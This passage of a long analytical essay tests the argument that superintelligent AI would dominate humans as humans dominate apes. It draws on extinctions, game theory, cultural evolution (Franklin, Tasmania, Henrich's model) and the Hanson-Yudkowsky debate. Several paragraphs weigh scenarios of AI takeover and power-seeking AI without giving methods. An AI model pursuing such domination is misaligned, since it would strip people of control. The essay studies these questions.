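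The table gives approximate dates for the main steps. The dates for the first *Homo sapiens* and for symbolic behaviour come from *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026). Archaeologists often revise the other dates.

| Step | Years ago | Share of the species' history already over |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0% |
| Clear signs of symbolic behaviour | 77,000 | 74% |
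| People in Australia | 50,000 or more | up to 83% |
| Last Neanderthals | 40,000 | 87% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 96% |
| First large settlements | 9,000 | 97% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 98% |
| Steam-powered industry | 250 | 99.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 80 | 99.97% |

Chapman's argument is strongest for the bottom of the table, since human brains did not grow between the first farms and the first factories. His claim is much too strong for the period before farming. By the time farming began, humans had spread from Africa across Asia, Europe, Australia and the Americas, and lived in places as different as deserts and the edge of the Arctic. No other ape has spread nearly as far, and chimpanzees remained in equatorial Africa.

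Many of the largest animals disappeared as humans spread. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and giant kangaroos died out during the last ice age or the warm period that followed. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a 2024 review, these losses happened around the world and in every climate zone, and nothing like them had occurred in the previous 66 million years. Large land animals from many unrelated groups died out, while small animals, sea creatures and plants lost very few species.

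Researchers still disagree about what caused the extinctions. According to the review, most current studies attribute them at least partly to humans, and climate change is the most credible rival explanation. Hunting more easily explains why the losses were concentrated among large land animals, since hunters prefer big animals and big animals breed slowly. Climate change would presumably have harmed many plants and small animals too. The two causes could also have worked together, with hunters killing the last of the herds that a changing climate had already reduced.

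Even if hunters caused most of the extinctions, they may have had far less control over their prey than people now have over gorillas. If a population of a million large animals can grow by at most 2 percent a year and hunters kill 3 percent a year, it shrinks by about 1 percent a year, and the last animal dies after roughly 1,400 years. No hunter would see much change in a lifetime, and nobody would have planned the outcome. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small, steady advantage can destroy a species that cannot adjust.

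Human ancestors may have affected other animals much earlier. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, studied fossils from the last four million years. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Large carnivores died out faster as hominin brains grew and as the vegetation changed. This is the best evidence against Chapman, because it connects brain size with power over rivals long before farms or cities. But it is a correlation, and hominin brains grew through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily then, such as better tools or larger groups, could produce a similar result.

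The Neanderthals ought to be the most informative case, because they were also human and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had moved into their territory. Some researchers think the newcomers outcompeted them through better technology, wider social networks or greater numbers. Others point to an unstable climate, or to Neanderthal populations so small that inbreeding and bad luck could have wiped them out. The two groups also had children together, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so Neanderthals may have partly been absorbed into the *Homo sapiens* population. Nobody knows whether Neanderthals were less intelligent than the *Homo sapiens* of their time, so a fairly small difference in intelligence may have been enough for one group to replace the other, or *Homo sapiens* may have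 replaced them without any advantage in intelligence.

### A threshold, and whether there is another

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concludes that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests a dividing line, with the animals above it winning against those below, rather than a rule that the smarter animal wins. On this threshold account, humans are above the line, but chimpanzees and leopards are both below it, so the chimpanzees' greater intelligence brings them little power.

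The author's best guess is that the threshold involves passing on knowledge and adding to it over generations, which humans do far more than any other animal. Commenters suggest other candidates, including weapons better than any animal's teeth or claws, and artificial shelter and stored food. Each would explain why power did not increase in step with brain size. But if the threshold is a property of individual brains, humans crossed it long before most of the results appeared. Someone observing humans 200,000 years ago might have seen only an unusual ape, with no sign that it would later build cities.

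On the threshold account, premise 4 is wrong as stated. The size of a gap in intelligence matters less than whether a threshold lies within it. A machine could be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees and gain only a modest advantage, if there is no further threshold between humans and the machine. If there is one, a much smaller gap might give the machine a large advantage.

Human history can't show which of these is true. Suppose we could measure ability and power, and chimpanzees scored 30 for ability and humans 100. On one theory, power is about 1 for any ability below 50 and about 1,000 for any ability above it. On another, the same is true up to an ability of 150, where power jumps again to a million. The two theories make the same predictions about every animal that has ever lived, because none has had an ability above 150. The one jump we know of, between chimpanzees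 and humans, shows that such jumps are possible, but it doesn't show how many there are or how far apart they are.

The post's author therefore calls it an open question whether a similar divide separates people from future machines, and sees no good reason to be 90 percent confident that it does. Two commenters, with only one past example to reason from, disagree about whether there could be another such threshold. One proposes that it might be the ability to live indefinitely and make copies of oneself. The other thinks there can't be one, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, which would leave only differences of speed.

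### When the abler side backs down

Premise 4 also depends on the kind of conflict. Another commenter on the post complains that people who expect the more intelligent side to win often have chess or Go in mind. Those games are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In most real conflicts both sides can lose, and sometimes both can gain.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price studied such conflicts in 1973 with what is now called the hawk-dove game. They wanted to explain why animals of the same species so often settle disputes without serious injury, as when a stag gives way to a rival. In the game, two animals want the same resource. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove threatens but retreats if the other attacks. Suppose the resource is worth 4 points and a serious injury means losing 10. Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, for an average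 of −3. Two Doves each have an even chance of getting the resource, for an average of 2. The table gives the first animal's average payoff.

| | Second animal plays Hawk | Second animal plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **First animal plays Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **First animal plays Dove** | 0 | 2 |

The best reply to a Dove is to play Hawk, and the best reply to a Hawk is to play Dove. In a large population where a share *p* of the animals play Hawk, the average payoffs are

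Hawk: −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*

Dove: 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

Hawks and Doves do equally well when *p*, the share of Hawks, is 0.4. If Hawks become more common than that, they do worse than Doves and their share falls, and if they become rarer, their share rises. The two types therefore coexist, and natural selection produces this balance without any animal having to understand the game.

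The commenter's main point is that a less able side can win some conflicts by binding itself to a threat, which takes very little intelligence. Suppose one side binds itself to play Hawk whatever happens, and the other side knows it. The other side can then fight and lose 3 on average, or give way and get 0. A rational opponent gives way, however much more intelligent it is, and the committed side takes the whole 4. Cold War strategists discussed automatic retaliation for the same reason. Hitting back may bring no benefit once an enemy has struck, so the threat is more believable if no person can reconsider it.

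This is a sound objection to premise 4 as a universal rule, but it assumes that both sides face the same payoffs. An abler side might change them. Suppose better armour cuts its loss from injury from 10 to 2. Against a Hawk it now averages (4 − 2)/2 = 1 from fighting, compared with 0 from retreating, so it will fight whatever the other side has promised. The less able side still averages −3 from a fight and does better to give way. Humans with spears and fire changed their contest with leopards in roughly this way. An abler side might also be the first to commit to fighting. Under the hawk-dove argument, the weaker side is therefore protected only as long as it can do serious harm that the other side can't prevent.

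Some species that could harm each other do better by getting along. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on how a powerful AI might treat people, gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves roam among them. According to the essay, cooperation can survive when its benefits outweigh the risk. If the benefits disappeared, the arrangement might end.

### Intelligence as a danger to the species that has it

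In his August 2026 paper, Klotz accepts that humans dominate the planet but doubts that general intelligence is a successful strategy in the long run. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have existed for billions of years. He also looks at mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about three quarters of all species died out, the survivors tended to be small animals with varied diets, many of which lived in burrows or in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards.

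Klotz's most original claim is that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species that has it. He calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and then only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks this was predictable, because a species that can change the world in fundamental ways can also wreck it by accident. He concludes that an artificial general intelligence would carry the same danger even if its goals matched ours.

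Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria is less fair than it looks, because those are whole groups of species and he compares them with a single species. Mammals as a group have existed for more than 200 million years. He acknowledges the related problem that we notice the simple lineages that lasted and forget the many that didn't. We also can't learn much about general intelligence from mass extinctions, because no species that lived through one had it.

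The evidence on large brains is mixed too. Klotz cites a 2016 study in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. But *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in the same wave of extinctions as the mammoths. The survivors' brains were on average 53 percent larger for their body size. *Slowly but Surely* reports that young primates survive better in species with larger brains, and adds that larger-brained species tend to have more stable populations.

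Klotz says the most compelling objection to his argument is that intelligence might prevent extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. He replies that no species has yet saved itself in this way, and that humans have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. He admits that the 300,000-year human record is too short to settle the matter. But his argument does little to weaken the species analogy, which is about power, not how long that power lasts. Humans can endanger themselves on this scale only because they have become so powerful, and a machine that eventually destroyed itself could still dominate people first.

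## Explorers, lost technologies and the part played by culture

Human brains were about as large before farming as they are now, so brain size cannot explain most of the power that humans have gained since then. The usual explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until they have something no individual could have invented alone. If culture explains human power over other animals, premise 2 of the species analogy is at best incomplete. A machine that was only cleverer than people might then lack what gave humans that power.

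One way to test this would be to put able adults in an unfamiliar place without local knowledge and see how they managed. Nobody would run such an experiment, but explorers have sometimes put themselves in that position.

### Franklin and Amundsen

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from England with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, a sea route around the north of America. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) calls it the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. It was Franklin's fourth journey to the Arctic, according to *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016). In 1846 ice trapped the ships off King William Island. When food ran short, the crews abandoned the ships and tried to escape on foot. Franklin and all 128 men with him died.

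The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. Their name for the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". Boyd and colleagues describe some of what a person had to know to live there. The best winter clothes came from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and waterproof boots needed a special double stitch. People heated their snow houses with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes in the ice, smelled it to check that the seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole with snow, hung a bit of down over the rest, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

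Franklin's men presumably had the same innate intelligence as the Inuit, and about two years to use it, but they didn't learn to live on the island. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters there. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to drive dog sleds, catch seals and sew warm clothes from skins. His expedition survived both winters and went on to make the first complete voyage through the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough.

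The comparison is not quite fair to Franklin's men. Amundsen had a crew of six, while about 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they left the ships. The Netsilik lived in small, mobile groups, and even they might have struggled to feed a hundred extra people in one place. The ice held the ships off the north-west of the island, but Uqsuqtuuq is on the south-east coast, more than 100 kilometres away. Scurvy had weakened the men, and lead from their tinned food may have too, though researchers disagree about how much the lead mattered. A few healthy men might have lasted longer with the same knowledge. But some of these handicaps were due to ignorance, since the Inuit avoided scurvy by eating fresh meat, often raw.

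Amundsen's success also shows how quickly an outsider can pick up parts of a culture. The Netsilik and their ancestors developed their techniques over many generations, but he learned enough of them in two winters to stay alive.

### Burke, Wills and the nardoo

In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food in the Australian interior on their way back from crossing the continent. Levy tells how Aboriginal people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard, seed-like cases that can be ground into flour. The explorers did not want to depend on people they considered inferior, so they turned down further help and gathered their own nardoo. They ground it and mixed it with water, as they had seen the local people do, but left out the earlier step of roasting the cases. The unroasted nardoo satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened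 the deaths of Burke and Wills.

Wills wrote in his diary that nardoo satisfied his appetite even as he became too weak to move, so the men lacked the usual sign, hunger, that something was wrong with their diet. They also couldn't have worked out that they were missing a vitamin, because chemists did not discover it until the twentieth century. The people who prepared nardoo safely did not know about the vitamin either.

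The missing step was probably not the only cause of death. The men were exhausted after months of travel on short rations, and nardoo is a poor diet however it is cooked. King, who had eaten the same flour, survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in and fed him until a rescue party arrived. But they gave him fish as well as nardoo, so his survival doesn't show how much the preparation mattered. Burke and Wills could also have learned from the Yandruwandha but chose not to, so they showed poor judgement as well as a lack of knowledge.

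Stories like these become famous because they end badly, but some stranded people do better. In 1743 four Russian walrus hunters were stranded on an uninhabited island in Svalbard, far north of Norway. Three were still alive when a ship found them six years later. They had made spears from nails, and a bow from driftwood and polar bear sinew. They improvised a great deal, with nobody to teach them, but they came from a coast where people had hunted in the Arctic for generations, so they brought a suitable culture with them.

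### How culture accumulates

People who build on earlier discoveries can do much better than equally intelligent people who start from nothing. Suppose a technique has ten essential steps, and a person has a one in five chance of discovering any given step in a lifetime. Someone who works alone has a chance of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, of finding all ten. If instead each generation keeps the steps it inherits and looks for the rest, the chance that someone has found a given step after twenty generations is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99 percent. The chance that the group has all ten is about 89 percent.

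Extra ability helps the lone inventor little at first. Someone with a two in five chance of finding each step has only about one chance in 9,500 of finding all ten. But a mind with a 95 percent chance at each step would find them all about 60 percent of the time. The stranded explorers therefore show that human intelligence is a poor substitute for culture in a hard environment, but not that a much greater intelligence would be. The calculation also assumes that people keep a useful step even before they have the others, which is not true of every technique.

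Boyd and colleagues explain why small improvements are easier to find than large ones. A very small random change to a bow is about as likely to make it better as worse, unless the bow is already perfect, but a large random change will nearly always make it worse. Improving a fairly good bow is therefore much easier than designing one from nothing, and people who inherit good bows start close to the best design.

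Their example of a real invention is the keel on West Greenland kayaks. When guns reached the area, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer imitated a European ship's rudder by fastening a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, partly under the water. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it anyway. Their versions were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. This unplanned change was crucial, because there the plates kept the kayaks straight enough for shooting. Over the next fifty years, hunters improved the keel in many small steps.

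People can also preserve a useful technique without knowing why it works. Holmes describes how Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, soak and boil manioc roots, then leave them for two days before eating them. This removes dangerous amounts of cyanide, but few cooks have seen cyanide poisoning, because everyone follows the recipe. A cook who dropped a step to save time would see nothing wrong at first.

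Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether other animals can build on each other's discoveries. They gave groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. The children taught each other, copied each other and gave away some of their rewards, and those who received more of this help tended to get further. The researchers saw no such pattern in the chimpanzees or capuchins. This doesn't prove that the help caused the success, and much of the teaching was in words, which the other species do not have. But the experiment suggests that the ability to accumulate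 culture depends partly on the kind of mind an animal has.

### Losing a technique

If a technique is beyond any individual, a group that loses it should have trouble getting it back. That happened to the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older and more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few fish although the streams were full of them. Boyd and colleagues report that the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but did not know how to make them. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.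 For about forty years, intelligent people had been unable to recreate tools they knew existed and badly needed.

The more famous example is Tasmania, which Henrich (2004) describes in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, before rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones also disappeared from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago.

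Henrich's explanation is that the island had too few people to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better, through luck or experiment. Let α be how far a typical copier falls short of the expert, and β how widely the copiers' results vary. The average copier then falls short by α − 0.577β, where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve Henrich uses for the results. The best of *N* copiers will typically be β ln *N* better than the average copier, and the next generation copies that person. So from one generation to the next, average skill changes by

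Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A group keeps its skill only if this is zero or more, which means that *N* must be at least

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill that is hard to copy has a large α compared with β. The critical number is about 1,700 learners if α/β is 8 and about 83 if α/β is 5. The table gives the change per generation in units of β.

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 5) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
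|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,700 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | +4.8 | +1.8 |

A thousand people would thus get steadily better at the easier skill while losing the harder one. This roughly matches Tasmania, where stone tools improved a little as bone tools disappeared. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 Tasmanians in the eighteenth century. With the same intelligence, they could have kept a skill with α/β of 8 if they had all learned from the same expert, but would have lost it if they lived in separate groups with a thousand learners each.

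Critics dispute both the evidence and the model. Some of the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, so the Tasmanians may never have fished much. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool coast had never developed fishing. The climate may also explain the loss of bone tools, since the Tasmanians probably used some of them to make warm clothing, which they needed less after the ice age. But Aboriginal people in the south of mainland Australia, where it is no colder, kept wearing warm possum-skin cloaks.

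The model also assumes that everyone can find and copy the best person. In many hunter-gatherer societies, children learn mainly from their parents and other relatives, which would make the size of the whole population matter less. The figure of 1,700 learners depends on a value of α/β that nobody has measured for any Tasmanian skill. In a later reply, Henrich (2006) explained that he had used "skill" broadly, to include knowledge, which lets the model apply to more things but makes α and β harder to measure.

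Statistical comparisons of other societies have not settled the matter. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* mentions studies of Pacific islands in which larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. But there are few islands to compare, and their peoples often share ancestors and trade with each other, so they are not independent cases. Some comparisons of hunter-gatherers elsewhere have found that tools are more complex where food is less reliable, and that population size makes little difference. Some archaeologists therefore doubt that population explains past changes in technology. Henrich and his colleagues answer that these critics ignore evidence linking population size to rates of innovation. Henrich's model shows how a population could lose skills without losing intelligence, but the Polar Inuit are better evidence that this has happened, because explorers saw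 the group before and after they regained the lost tools.

### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual intelligence more credit. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he notes that nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, which has evolved defences against being eaten, such as a deer's speed or a plant's poisons. Predators evolve better teeth or livers in response, but this takes many generations. Humans can work out how to beat a defence within a lifetime, by setting a trap or cooking a poisonous root, and the prey can respond only by evolving.

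Pinker describes an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon observed. The hunters recognised an active burrow by the insects around its entrance. They filled it with smoke, sealed the other exits where smoke came out, and listened for the animal underground. After they had dug several holes without finding it, one of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the tunnel went. They dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker thinks some of this reasoning came from earlier generations and some was new.

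Boyd and colleagues accept that humans are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes, but they disagree with Pinker and his allies about what copying adds. Pinker's side usually holds that one clever person works out a solution and others copy it to save themselves the trouble. Boyd and colleagues reply that if copying only saved effort, it would not make a population any better adapted.

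Copying can spread without making people more successful on average, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that knowing the right technique is worth 10 and that working it out takes effort equal to 4, so people who work it out gain 6. Copiers avoid that effort. While they are rare, they nearly always copy someone who worked out the technique recently, so they gain almost 10 and copying spreads. But conditions change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of them end up with outdated techniques. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 60 percent of the time, because they then gain 6 on average too. Everyone now does as well on average as they would if nobody copied. For culture to make people more successful, it also has to produce better techniques, for example by letting each generation improve on what it inherits.

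The two sides also differ over how well people understand their own techniques. The armadillo hunters understood theirs, while the manioc cooks did not. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish that are likely to be toxic, but Boyd and colleagues report that the women give different reasons for the taboos. Human societies use both kinds of technique, and examples can't show which has contributed more to human power. Pinker himself says that intelligence, language and cooperation each made the others more valuable.

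Even Pinker's account gives only limited support to the species analogy. He attributes human power over animals to how slowly animals develop defences, but people can invent new defences within a lifetime. A machine cleverer than people would have the same advantage over them only if it acted so fast, or so unexpectedly, that they could not respond in time.

### Hanson's forest

The economist Robin Hanson used the cultural argument against Yudkowsky in a public debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the transcript. They debated whether a few insights into how minds work could let a small team build a machine that improved itself and took over the world within weeks. Hanson said the "obvious explanation" for humans outgrowing chimpanzees was that humans could pass on what they learned. He imagined giving a group of people better brains and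 leaving them alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had so much more accumulated knowledge. He expected progress in AI to come from many small improvements that developers would share, as it does in other industries.

Yudkowsky answered that culture can't be the whole difference, because apes that grow up among people don't become scientists. He mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo famous for learning to communicate with humans. He also denied that a machine would be like the people in the forest, because once it could understand text, it could quickly absorb whatever it needed from the internet.

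Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to. Hanson agreed that a machine vastly smarter than any million people would be a serious problem, but he doubted that one team could get so far ahead of everyone else. His argument is therefore stronger against a sudden takeover by a single project than against the species analogy, which doesn't depend on how a superintelligence comes about. The AI systems built since then partly support both of them. As Yudkowsky expected, these systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But they needed that writing to become capable, which fits Hanson's view that a mind needs a great deal of knowledge as well as a good design.

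### Machines that inherit human culture

The cultural argument is strongest against a machine that has to start from nothing. Language models are trained on much of what people have written, so they are more like Amundsen, who learned Arctic survival skills from the Inuit, than Franklin.

A more basic reply is that the capacity for culture is itself a mental ability, since a gorilla in a library can't learn from the books. *The Social Learning Animal*, Econlib's review of a book by the biologist Kevin Laland, describes how human brains changed in structure as well as size. Laland, like Henrich, attributes this to feedback between brains and culture. Premise 2 can therefore be repaired to say that humans dominate because their minds can accumulate culture, which other animals' minds mostly can't do.

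If this is right, we can't easily say how much of human power comes from brains and how much from culture, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length. But we can ask why one rectangle is larger than another. Humans differ from chimpanzees in both brains and culture, while the Netsilik differed from Franklin's men only in culture, as far as anyone knows. A machine that had absorbed human knowledge would differ from people mainly in ability. We can learn little about that case from Franklin's fate, which shows the effect of a difference in knowledge when ability is the same.

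It is uncertain how much of human culture a machine can get from text. The philosopher Levy suggested in 2016 that AI systems could learn from digitised books, newspapers and novels. He added in a footnote that some know-how may be impossible to write down, and that a machine might need a suitable body to acquire it. For example, someone who has read about the seal hunter's piece of antler may still be unable to judge the shape of a breathing hole with it.

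Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that the written record is also narrow. About 80 percent of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000. They also warn that developers are running out of good human text and that training on the output of other AI systems could amplify errors. These gaps matter for many purposes but may matter less for power over people, because much of the knowledge behind modern weapons, medicines and computers is in technical writing in a few widely spoken languages. Some machines can also improve without human examples. The program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games.

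Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's main objection is that tests compare an AI system with one person writing an essay or diagnosing a disease, although human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, reviewers and institutions, and groups can outperform even their best members. The two researchers therefore call it a category error to treat humans and AI as competitors on the same terms. In *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, Halpin (2025) makes the related criticism that AI research has treated intelligence as a property of individuals from the beginning.

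Beating one expert is very different from beating a civilisation. A machine that outperforms any single chemist may still not outperform chemistry, which consists of hundreds of thousands of people with laboratories and two centuries of results. But that is a reason to compare groups with groups, and machines can form groups too. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger claim that AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate. As a general description, this is already out of date, since developers run groups of AI agents that divide up work and exchange messages. A machine can also draw on human institutions without replacing them, as any employee or customer does.

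### What copying would change

Machines could have a large advantage over people in passing on what they learn. Every child has to learn to read, and an expert's skill dies with her unless she has taught it. The owner of a digital mind can copy it with everything it knows, and can keep a spare copy so that a disaster like the epidemic among the Polar Inuit would not destroy any knowledge.

In Henrich's formula, perfect copying makes both α and β zero, because no copy is worse than the original and none is different. Average skill then stays constant, so a group of machines would have no critical size below which it began to lose skill. But it would also have no lucky errors to build on, so any improvement would have to come from new experience or deliberate experiment. If one copy learned something useful, its owner could in principle give the improvement to all the others at once, whereas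 even a good technique can take generations to spread among people.

However, adding more minds does not always make a group think better. The March 2026 blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* questions the idea that groups of AI agents will become superintelligent just because human groups are more intelligent than individuals.

The post points out that groups can be collectively stupid too, and that the returns from academic science seem to be falling as it grows. Identical copies could be especially prone to collective stupidity, because they would tend to make the same mistakes and miss them when checking each other's work.

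### Would machines need human diversity?

Levy argues for optimism. He accepts that machines could develop a cumulative culture of their own, and that it might become more powerful than ours is now, but he thinks they would then have a reason to keep people around and let them flourish. People tend to look for evidence that supports their own opinions and counts against other people's. This is a weakness in someone who thinks alone, but it can help a group, since each member is good at finding flaws in the others' ideas. It works only if the members disagree, because without enough variety, groups drift towards conformity or more extreme versions of what they already believed. Humans would offer machines a ready supply of different opinions and assumptions. Levy adds that people could adopt many of the machines' inventions and so avoid falling too far behind.

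Levy admits the argument is not decisive. Machines might simulate diversity with fewer resources than preserving the real thing would take, or their culture might advance in ways that harmed people more than it helped them. He says only detailed modelling could show how likely these outcomes are.

Levy's argument has other difficulties. Even if machines valued human opinions, they might need only a few thousand people, or a good archive of human writing. They might also value our ideas without giving us any freedom. If they were far enough ahead, they might gain little from human disagreement, much as a chess master learns little from arguing with beginners. Levy's argument is also mainly about what machines would want, whereas the species analogy is about what they could do. He offers a reason why powerful machines might spare us, but similar reasons have not always been enough to protect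 apes. Groups of wild chimpanzees have their own traditions of tool use, which scientists value and study, but people continue to clear the forests where the chimpanzees live.

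## Language and science: whether the step from ape to human can be repeated

A machine trained on human writing starts out with the language and accumulated knowledge that apes lack. It may go much further than people have. But premise 3 of the species analogy requires it to get as far beyond people as people are beyond apes. Some writers think this is impossible, because most of the distance between apes and people came from a step that can happen only once.

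### From nothing to something

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the species analogy deceptive. He thinks the two most important differences between modern humans and chimpanzees are symbolic language, which lets people think and talk about complex concepts, and cumulative technology. He describes both as going from zero to one. Language lets any educated person learn about the history of life or the likely future of the universe, subjects about which a chimpanzee can learn nothing.

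Vinding argues that nobody can repeat these steps. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a greater mind could only make the predictions slightly better. Biologists have already worked out the basics of evolution, which "can only be done once". People already store knowledge in books and on hard disks, and a bigger store would differ only in size. Vinding accepts that such improvements can be significant but expects them to matter less than the original steps did. On this threshold account, no threshold remains above us, so a machine's advantage over people would be quantitative.

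He thinks the two steps happened gradually between early humans and today's, through the exchange of ideas among many people rather than through better brains. He mainly disputes the forecast that a single AI project will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and says he is not arguing for complacency about AI.

Vinding is right that language can begin only once, but that is true of every beginning. A child learns to read only once and can still learn algebra for the first time later. His conclusion also requires that no equally important beginnings remain, and the history of language can't show that.

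Whether a change counts as zero-to-one also depends on how we describe it. Vinding says that humans went from harvesting no energy, apart from what they digested, to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. That is a little over twenty times the energy in the food of 8 billion people. The change is therefore a step from nothing to something if we exclude food, but roughly a twentyfold increase if we include it. A civilisation that captured the Sun's whole output would have about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use now. Vinding would correctly call this a quantitative difference, but it is far larger than the increase he considers unrepeatable.

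Refining a theory can have large effects too. Physicists in 1890 had theories that worked well for most of what they saw around them. They knew nothing about nuclear reactions, in which a kilogram of uranium can release about three million times as much energy as a kilogram of burning coal. If refinement includes discoveries like nuclear reactions, a machine that could only refine human science might still become very powerful. But many of the physicists of 1890 lived to learn the new physics, and understood it without great trouble.

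### Describing a greater mind

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that machines more intelligent than people would bring about a change he called the singularity. *What is the Singularity?* reprints his claim that the world would then be as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". He also suggested that such minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

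Robin Hanson, in a passage that Vinding quotes, thinks goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, not because the gap between the two is so large. People can understand abstract ideas, and their sciences of mind have concepts for describing many kinds of minds, including minds more capable than their own.

Vinding also quotes the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built around a star to use all of its energy. Naam says he could calculate how much computing it could do. He could also say something about its delays, because nothing travels faster than light. If it were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a message would take nearly 17 minutes to cross it, however intelligent it was. Its resources would be finite, so he expects different patterns of information within it to compete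 for them. Game theory and evolutionary theory describe how such competition tends to go, whereas chimpanzees know nothing comparable about human politics.

Sometimes this kind of knowledge provides a defence. Suppose two people share a long list of random numbers and shift each letter of a message along the alphabet by the next number on the list. An eavesdropper without the list can only guess, because every message of the same length is equally likely. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and his proof holds however intelligent the eavesdropper is, as long as the list is truly random, secret and used only once. Goldfish have no such defence against us. But a very clever eavesdropper might trick one of the two people into handing over the list, and the proof does not help them predict how.

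Hanson and Naam are therefore persuasive about what people could know in general, but much less so about whether people could predict particular actions. People can use physics to work out what a machine can't do, and may be able to use economics to work out roughly what it will want. They still might not be able to predict what it will do next, just as an economist may know that a company wants to make a profit without knowing what it will sell next year.

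In a 1998 reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a human-level mind could understand higher minds at least in a general way. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a view like Hanson's plausible. He imagined a mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because it drew on vast amounts of information outside its awareness. People could perhaps follow such a mind's decisions without knowing where its hunches came from.

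### Universal explainers

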